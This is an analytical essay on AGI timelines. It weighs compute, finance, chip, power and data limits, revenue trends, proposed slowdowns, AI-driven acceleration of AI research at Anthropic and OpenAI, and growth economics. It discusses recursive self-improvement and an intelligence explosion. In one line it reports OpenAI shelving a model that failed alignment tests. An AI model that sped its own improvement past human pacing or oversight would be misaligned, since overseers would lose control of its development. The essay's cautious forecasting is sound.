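The most thorough public check of these limits is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. It concludes that training compute can keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, when the largest models would use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. It explicitly makes no prediction about when this would produce AGI, because nobody knows how much compute AGI needs or whether compute alone is enough.

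By their own figures, a leading training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chip capacity, and that capacity is growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year for five years, the share would rise to 40%. At fivefold growth, the rate Epoch now reports, it would reach 121%, which is impossible. Even if chip capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, fivefold growth in compute would mean that training a single model took up 80% of it. Somewhat longer training runs would lower these shares, but fivefold growth all the way to 2030 still looks unlikely unless chip production speeds up.

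**Investment.** Epoch expected the largest cluster of chips in 2030 to cost about $200 billion. That no longer seems extravagant, because spending has grown so much since. The biggest cloud companies will invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Their investment has been growing about 70% a year. At that rate, it would reach $5.8 trillion in 2030, more than 5% of today's world economy.

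These companies used to pay for data centers out of profits. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed their investment on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, when they would need to start borrowing, selling shares or drawing on savings. Lenders have been willing so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Google and Broadcom, which both profit from the program, promised to cover part of the losses if payments stop. Lenders without that guarantee, who would also be repaid last, received 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for those with it.

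Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The evidence supports this for the next year or two but is weaker for 2029, when the sums would be several times larger. The guarantees also mean that if an AI developer fails, some of its suppliers will lose money too.

**Chips.** Todd thinks chip production is a harder limit than money. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, which already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. Once that share doubles, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Todd cites an estimate that ASML may be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip output from 2029. With chips improving 30% a year, compute would grow by about 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3).

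Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on work by the AI Futures Project, similarly projects that growth in global AI compute will slow from 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because there will be too few lithography machines. Even so, it projects that the world's AI data centers will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031.

An earlier warning of this sort has not come true yet. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and having something to use, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year at the time, and that growth has since sped up. Growth in new chip capacity worldwide did slow, from about sixfold in 2023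 to 2.5-fold, but Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowing after that.

Lead times remain a strong argument that chip production could limit AI growth through 2030. Epoch estimates that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, so one begun today would open around 2031. TSMC can upgrade existing factories in about two years, but AI revenue earned in 2028 could not fund a new factory in time for 2030.

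**Electricity.** Epoch projects that the largest training run of 2030 will need about 10 gigawatts, more than all but the largest power plants produce. The biggest data centers are now approaching one gigawatt, and the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a 10-gigawatt site would open in the second half of 2029, and companies can also split a run between sites. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, so doubling the price of electricity would add little to the total cost. But building 10 gigawatts would cost $380 billion, nearly twice what Epoch expected for the largest cluster.

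Power supply for a whole country is more of a worry. Europe 2031 expects a little under 70% of AI compute to be in the US in 2031, which would need about 255 gigawatts, a fifth of all the generating capacity the US has today. Todd cites projections by the research organization RAND that the US will add almost 160 gigawatts between 2024 and 2028, for all purposes. Even if the chips get made, there may well not be enough power to run all of them.

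**Data.** Epoch estimates that training runs could use up all publicly available human text before 2030, perhaps before 2027. Images and video might increase the supply tenfold. Reinforcement learning needs much less human text because the model trains on its own correct answers. The LessWrong essay *Slowdown After 2028* raised the possibility that such training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. The autumn's mathematical proofs make that hard to believe about mathematics. A data shortage could still hold models back on work that is hard to check.

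### Whether 2030 is a turning point

Todd argues from these limits that either AI reaches AGI by about 2028 to 2032 or progress slows. Inputs can't keep tripling unless AI earns enough to pay for its own expansion or becomes good enough to replace human researchers.

Todd estimates that if compute growth falls to 50% a year, two years' worth of recent progress would take three to five years. A simple calculation gives a similar range. At 12-fold growth a year, effective compute increases 144-fold in two years. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the same increase takes 3.3 years. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, because researchers have less new compute for experiments, it takes 4.5 years. Todd's estimate rises to five to seven years if growth in the research workforce also slows sharply.

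A time horizon that now doubles every 3.6 months would then double every five to nine months, about as fast as it did before 2024. This would matter little for software tasks if models can do year-long ones by the time the slowdown begins. It would matter more for work where AI can so far handle only shorter tasks. Naam, for example, estimates a 16-minute horizon in OpenAI's internal use. Doubling every 3.6 months, that horizon would reach a year's work in August 2030. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months at the start of 2029, it would get there in early 2032.

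Suppose that nobody knows how much effective compute AGI takes, and that each tenfold increase is as likely as any other to be enough. The chance of reaching AGI in a given year, if it hasn't arrived already, is then roughly proportional to the number of tenfold increases in that year. That number is 1.08 at 12-fold annual growth, 0.65 at 4.5-fold growth and 0.48 at threefold growth. A slowdown around 2030 from 12-fold growth to one of the lower rates would therefore cut the yearly chance by 40 to 55%, leaving AGI in 2033 about half as likely as AGI in 2028.

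The drop might not happen if reaching AGI requires a new idea, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job. The chance of finding one depends on how many researchers are looking and how much compute they have for experiments, and both should be higher in 2032 than in 2028 even if they are growing more slowly. Todd would presumably reply that each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs an ever larger workforce. That describes a long run of small improvements well, but it is less clear that it applies to a single missing idea.

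If the limits are real, Todd's argument establishes that forecasters can't assume the present trend will continue unchanged to 2035. It isn't evidence that AGI will arrive by 2030, because "AGI or a slowdown" is just as true if AGI has a 5% chance as if it has a 95% chance. Progress could continue during a slowdown. Epoch sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since companies would go on adding chips and improving them, and Todd allows for a path on which progress slows and AGI follows in the early 2030s. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a more pessimistic forecast, in which, without a transformative commercial success, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

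### From $100 billion of revenue to $10 trillion

AI companies can avoid being limited by money only if their revenue keeps growing. The leading ones together earn about $100 billion a year, and Todd notes that this has more than tripled annually for over four years. If it keeps tripling each year from October 2026, it will grow 100-fold to $10 trillion in log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years, or by December 2030.

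| Growth per year | Years to $10 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 times (Todd's rate for 2026 to September) | 2.7 | Mid-2029 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | December 2030 |
| 2 times | 6.6 | Mid-2033 |
| 1.5 times | 11.4 | Early 2038 |

Todd chose $10 trillion because it is a little under a tenth of the world economy, and he thinks that only systems close to AGI could earn so much. He calls it an order-of-magnitude guess.

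Revenue is a useful check on benchmarks because customers don't pay for test scores. But extrapolating its growth can't provide separate evidence that AGI is near, because revenue will keep tripling only if the models keep getting much more useful, and whether they will is what's in question.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It suggests that the acceleration in 2026 may be a one-time spurt, which began when coding agents became good enough to rely on in late 2025. Something similar happened with ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024.

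Then OpenAI's revenue stopped growing, at least for a while. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) that it was about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. If it had been tripling each year, it would have risen by a fifth in those two months, to $60 billion. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing".

Two flat months at one company can't overturn a four-year trend, and they have several possible explanations. Customers may have moved to Anthropic. OpenAI may also have run short of chips. Epoch estimated in the spring that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. Revenue figures also depend on accounting. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) found that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion had counted sales through partners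 in full, as Anthropic does and OpenAI normally doesn't. An error of that size changes the projected date for reaching $10 trillion by only a couple of months, but it could easily create or hide a slowdown within a single quarter.

OpenAI's losses are more troubling. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together burn more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training. They could reduce their losses by training less, but that would slow progress. Until they do, they depend on investors who believe the trend will continue.

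### Crashes, war and deliberate delay

If those investors lost confidence, computing power would grow more slowly but probably wouldn't shrink. At the recent growth rate, chips sold within the past year make up about 60% of the world's AI computing power. If spending on chips halved and each dollar bought 1.5 times as much performance as the year before, the new chips would still add about 45% to the total, before subtracting retired chips. A crash would do more harm to companies that depend on outside funding, and some might have to stop training leading models.

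A war over Taiwan would be worse, because Todd expects that an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of leading AI chips. Developers could keep using the chips they had, and he thinks an emergency effort in the US could restore some supply within a couple of years. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave an invasion before 2030 a 25% chance. If the risk is spread evenly over that period, the chance of an invasion in the three years from now to the end of 2029 is about 17%.

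People may also slow AI down on purpose. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. If there were four such models before the end of 2030, the waits would total eight to 12 months. That is enough to move a forecast of mid-2030 into 2031, though developers would surely do other work while they waited.

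The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it. Strong AI legislation became much more likely after the Democrats won both houses in November, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), but President Trump would still have to sign it. His adviser David Sacks called even Amodei's milder plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

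OpenAI has already delayed a model without any new law requiring it to. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited only weeks. Such delays hold back economic effects more than capability, because a company can still learn from a shelved model and use it internally.

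Calling AGI by 2030 inevitable means that nothing even slightly likely to happen would prevent it. Altman and Hassabis backed Amodei's call in September, so three of the people best known for predicting AGI by about 2030 have also asked for its development to slow down, which would be pointless if nobody could slow it.

The risks are too large to support even the weaker claim that AGI will "almost certainly" arrive by 2030. A probability of 95% leaves 5% for everything that could go wrong. If there is a 17% chance of an invasion of Taiwan, and an invasion has even odds of pushing AGI past 2030, that risk alone creates a more than 8% chance of missing the deadline. Forecasts that extend a trend usually leave such events out, and Todd attaches the condition "absent a major pause" to his. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance if nothing interrupts progress, and a 20% chance that something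 delays it past the deadline, should give it 48% overall.

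## Estimating how far AI will speed up its own research

Money, chips and power limit how fast AI companies can add compute, but they limit the search for better algorithms less directly. The companies are handing more of that search to AI. If AI becomes good enough at it, progress could speed up even while compute growth slows. Most of the forecasts with the earliest dates for AGI rely on this speed-up.

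### The feedback argument

AI models already do part of the research at the companies that make them. They help a company find improvements faster, so its next model arrives sooner and is better at research. That model does more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and its extreme form, in which years of progress take months, an intelligence explosion.

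The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can stall. More help from AI produces few extra discoveries if researchers are mostly waiting for something else, such as compute for their experiments. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The time between advances keeps shrinking only if AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining discoveries.

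Suppose that AGI needs five more years of progress at the old pace (an invented figure), and that AI has just doubled the pace. The first year's worth of progress then takes six months, and the arrival date depends on how long each later year's worth takes.

| Time for each year's worth of progress | Total for five | Date, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (no speed-up) | 60 months | November 2031 |
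| 6 months, then 20% longer each time | 45 months | August 2030 |
| 6 months each time | 30 months | May 2029 |
| 6 months, then 20% shorter each time | 20 months | July 2028 |

Doubling the pace once saves 30 months here, and the feedback saves only another ten. The feedback matters far more for later progress. In the last row, ten years' worth of progress takes 27 months, and any amount of progress takes at most 30. Some physical limit would stop this acceleration long before progress became infinite, but this feedback is how a model of AI research can show superintelligence arriving within a year of an automated researcher.

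### How much faster the whole job gets

The software engineer whose whole job went only 1.8 times as fast is one case of a general formula. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI speeds up only the tasks that take a fraction f of research time, the overall speedup can never exceed 1 / (1 − f). For example, if f is one half, finishing those tasks instantly would only double the overall speed.

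| Share of the work sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Done instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A company could therefore automate most of its research, see a modest speed-up, and then see a very large one when AI takes over the last few tasks.

The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but researchers tend to use more code when it takes less effort to produce. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half of researchers' time, they could have used at most twice as much code. So either the proportions have changed or about three-quarters of the code merged that quarter is surplus.

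A July 2026 note from METR instead uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economics formula in which more of one input partly makes up for less of another. It raises the increase in code to the power of the share of time that coding used to take. With a share of one half, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or 2.8, times the research output per person. If half of the code is padding, the increase in output falls to 4^0.5, or 2 times.

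Research labor is also only one input to progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, models the pace of software progress as proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45. In his model, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done make software progress 1.8 times as fast. But models also improve through larger training runs, which the extra research labor doesn't affect. On Todd's figures, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so making algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. Taken together, these estimates imply that eight times as much code makes AI progress about a third faster.

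### What the AI companies report

OpenAI reported that agents working unaided completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers chose to give them in October 2026. This doesn't mean that AI does 46% of the research, because the figure excludes tasks that researchers didn't hand over. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

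OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives more detail on how the company measures this. An AI classifier judges whether each session succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. By mid-August, agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but very little of what they wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI considers its goal of an automated research "intern" met and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

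Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

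Staff surveys of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds people up, give much higher figures. The August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project cites surveys in which Anthropic employees put their coding uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and at 4 the following April. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by the autumn staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 from unreleased models.

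People have been poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. METR began a new trial with better tools that August but considers its data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their refusal is some evidence that the tools had become useful. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR also found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

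### Whether progress at Anthropic has already doubled

The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR staff who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

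The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

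METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment from Anthropic and had the right to disclose that there were redactions, so its estimate deserves more weight than a company's own announcement, though it is still one team's judgment about one company.

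If the estimate is right, AI must be making researchers much more productive. Cotra, who wasn't part of the METR team at Anthropic, works backwards from the doubling to estimate by how much. Since training compute isn't growing faster, software has to improve about two to three times as fast as before. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, effective labor has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, she raises this to about ten, and stresses that it could be substantially more or less. Her figure is close to the uplift of 12 that staff report, but the agreement is weak evidence because her range is wide and such reports have been unreliable.

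Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute causes some of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's formula, raising both labor and experiment compute 1.9-fold makes software progress 1.9 times as fast. Raising labor alone makes it 1.4 times as fast, which accounts for 47% of the gain. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

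That objection doesn't rule out the feedback loop, since on this account AI's usefulness makes the extra compute worth buying. But the supply of chips would limit the loop.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project has the best-known model of the whole process. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model adds the work of human engineers and AI agents to get total coding labor. It combines this with compute to estimate how many experiments the company can run, then accounts for research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and learning from them. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thinks the best researchers' taste is worth about four times the median researcher's. The model then calculates the pace of software progress,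 which determines how capable the next AI is and so how much coding and research it can take over.

To estimate when the automated coder will arrive, the August update extends trends in coding uplift, AI company revenue and time horizons. The forecasters give most weight to uplift, and they illustrate that method with a simple version in which (uplift − 1) doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

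Present uplift is the weakest of these inputs. The same calculation gives September 2027 if present uplift is 4, the figure from Anthropic's April survey, and spring 2030 if it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

The three trends gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views.

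Complexity is another concern. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the version published in December 2025 had 33 parameters, and changing one of them could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and it matters less after the switch to uplift. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation in about 2032, though it predates the autumn's evidence.

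### How the dates have moved

The scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later, and those dates moved later still over the following nine months. The table uses figures from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than matching most people.

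| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update changed it only slightly. METR's assessment of Anthropic then led to a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the assessment to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

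All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance of AGI, by their demanding definition, before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

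| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on automated work, extended | Late 2027 |
| Staff-reported uplift, extended | Mid-2028 |

The full model gives the earliest date, and it includes further acceleration from automation. Most of the other methods extend recent trends without that acceleration, so a forecast of an automated researcher in 2027 or 2028 doesn't depend on self-reinforcing progress, though going from there to AGI by the end of 2027 almost certainly does. The methods also share much of their evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic, so they should carry much less weight than five independent forecasts.

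Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors. Their forecast has also moved so far that it is hard to put much trust in its latest version. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 to 2035 in nine months, and ten months later he gave AGI at least a 35% chance before 2028. Some of this movement may come from a change in the question, since the group decided only in August that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A July update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the quantitative measures in *AI 2027* at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

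### Experiments, harder ideas and data

Compute for experiments is the most serious obstacle to a runaway loop. An AI can write a thousand proposals for training a better model in an afternoon, but the company still needs chips to find out which work. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August, but the researchers also had much more compute than in 2025.

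Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that better researchers learn more from each experiment. Under Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labor with no additional compute still makes software progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labor makes it 12.6 times as fast. But the formula assumes that labor can substitute for compute without limit. If some ideas can be tested only in a large training run, there is a limit to how much extra labor alone can speed up progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

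Cotra thinks acceleration could compound very quickly, but even she has to account for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes two years' worth of discoveries in one year uses up the easy ones twice as fast, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She replies that it probably will, because AI labor isn't limited by hiring. Reported uplift rose from 4 to about 12 within a year, which fits her view, though the usual doubts about self-reports apply. Whether AI improves faster than ideas get harder is what separates the last row of the first table from the second, and less than a year of rapid progress at one company isn't enough to settle it.

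The need for real-world data is a smaller obstacle to automating AI research than to reaching AGI. Much of AI research happens on computers, where experiments produce their own data and a program can often score the result. Learning to run a negotiation or treat a patient requires information from outside the data center, and a faster AI doesn't make people or their bodies respond faster. Lifland assumes in his model that data improves in step with algorithms, and he guesses that modeling data separately would make his forecast dates slightly later. The delay would probably be longer for work where nobody can generate good training examples artificially.

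### Where forecasters disagree

In 2025, before most of this evidence existed, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot survey on the feedback argument. They surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace.

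The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The organizers then asked for forecasts that assumed AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Assuming that AI beat people at day-long research tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected that by 2027. The groups differed more when they assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The experts then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

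A twofold speed-up at Anthropic doesn't meet the survey's threshold of six years' worth of progress in two years. The last two-year period that counts is 2027 and 2028, and progress would reach the threshold if, for example, it ran at twice the old pace in 2027 and four times the old pace in 2028. The medians are only suggestive because the survey had so few participants and some of their answers differed by orders of magnitude.

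The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the effects on society. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when supposing that AI progress sped up threefold, or even tenfold, but this didn't close the gap. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, which they expected to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI at all, and they thought that technical and physical barriers, along with human intervention, would probably prevent such extreme effects.

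## Translating AI capability into economic growth

Faster AI research leads to better models, but GDP rises only when people use those models to produce more of what other people buy. Standard growth theory is consistent with explosive growth in output once machines can do all the work. Economists who doubt this will happen soon mostly argue that machines won't be doing some of the work yet, and that the machines take a long time to build.

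### Why theory permits an explosion

The usual textbook starting point is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is the economy's output, K is its capital (buildings, machines, computers and software) and L is its labor. A is total factor productivity, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about 0.4 in the US. If K doubles while A and L stay the same, output rises by only 32% (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). The next doubling costs twice as much and raises output by the same 32%. Investment alone can't keep growth high because the number of people available to use the machines is limited.

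Now suppose that machines can do every task that workers do. A firm that needs more labor can buy more capital instead, and output becomes proportional to capital: Y = BK, where B is what a dollar of capital produces in a year. Doubling capital then doubles output, and the economy grows at

g = sB − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year.

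Removing labor as a limit doesn't guarantee fast growth, though. Korinek and colleagues put US capital at about 3.5 times a year's output, so B, the output per unit of capital, is about 0.29. They assume that 5% of capital wears out each year. If people invest a quarter of output, the growth rate g is 0.25 × 0.29 − 0.05, or about 2%, which is no faster than now. If machines were productive enough to earn back their cost in a year, B would be 1 and the economy would grow by 20% a year. Moll and Imas get a short-term explosion from a "souped-up" version of this kind of textbook model with innocuous-looking parameter values, and stress that standard theory doesn't confine growth to single digits.

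Growth would also accelerate if AI did research, because B would then keep rising. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sees a precedent in the last 10,000 years, when growth in world output sped up greatly. For most of that time, more output supported more people, who produced more and had more ideas. This feedback ended when richer families began to have fewer children, and for 150 years income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate. AI that could replace workers would restore the feedback, since a richer economy could build more AI.

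### When some tasks stay human

AI will take over some tasks well before others, so economists often treat output as a combination of many tasks. Korinek and colleagues use this function, given here in slightly simpler notation:

Y = (Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with yᵢ = A pᵢ ℓᵢ + qᵢ kᵢ

Here yᵢ is the amount of task i that people and machines do, and ωᵢ is the share of spending that went to it before AI. The task uses ℓᵢ units of labor and kᵢ units of capital, with productivities pᵢ and qᵢ. A now stands for the stock of ideas, which makes labor more productive at every task. The plus sign means a machine can completely replace a worker within a task.

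The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, just as a car needs four wheels no matter how cheap wheels become. At σ = 1, each task keeps the same share of spending no matter how cheap that task becomes.

Suppose AI makes half of all tasks, measured by spending, ten times more productive, and workers and machines can move freely between tasks. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, output rises to 1.8 times its original level, matching the speedup in the software engineer's whole job when AI made half of it ten times faster. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, output rises to 10^0.5 = 3.2 times its original level. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5, which gives 2.3 times.

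| Productivity gain on half of tasks | Fixed proportions | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | Unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the tasks humans still do limit total output, even if AI does the other half for free. Nobody knows this elasticity well, and published estimates fall on both sides of one.

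The example also assumes that workers move from the tasks AI has made easy to the others. If nobody could move, the economy with fixed proportions would gain nothing, because it would have ten times as much of half its tasks but no more of the rest. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would grow by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.3. The effect on GDP therefore depends partly on how easily workers can change occupations, such as from accountant to nurse.

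After the tenfold improvement, the human tasks' share of spending rises from half to 91% with fixed proportions, or to 76% with an elasticity of 0.5. Farming and manufacturing similarly became so productive that their share of GDP fell. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, concludes that tasks that are "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth. The people who do those tasks could become very well paid.

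Economists call such tasks weak links. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) measured the effect of weak links on past US growth. Improving the machines that did a fixed set of tasks added relatively little, and most growth came from shifting more tasks to machines that were improving quickly.

Weak links limit how much a given amount of automation can add to output, but output can keep growing as long as automation keeps spreading. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and machines cost nothing, output is proportional to one divided by the share of tasks that people still do. Cutting that share from a half to a quarter doubles output, and cutting it to an eighth doubles it again. Growth of 15% a year would require the human share to shrink by 13% of its current level every year.

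Charles Jones, who co-wrote that paper, thinks this could take decades. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of his article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, argues that weak links will slow AI's effect but not cancel it. Growth might pass 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of these links. Jones wrote the article before he joined Anthropic in mid-2026 and helped build the company's economic model.

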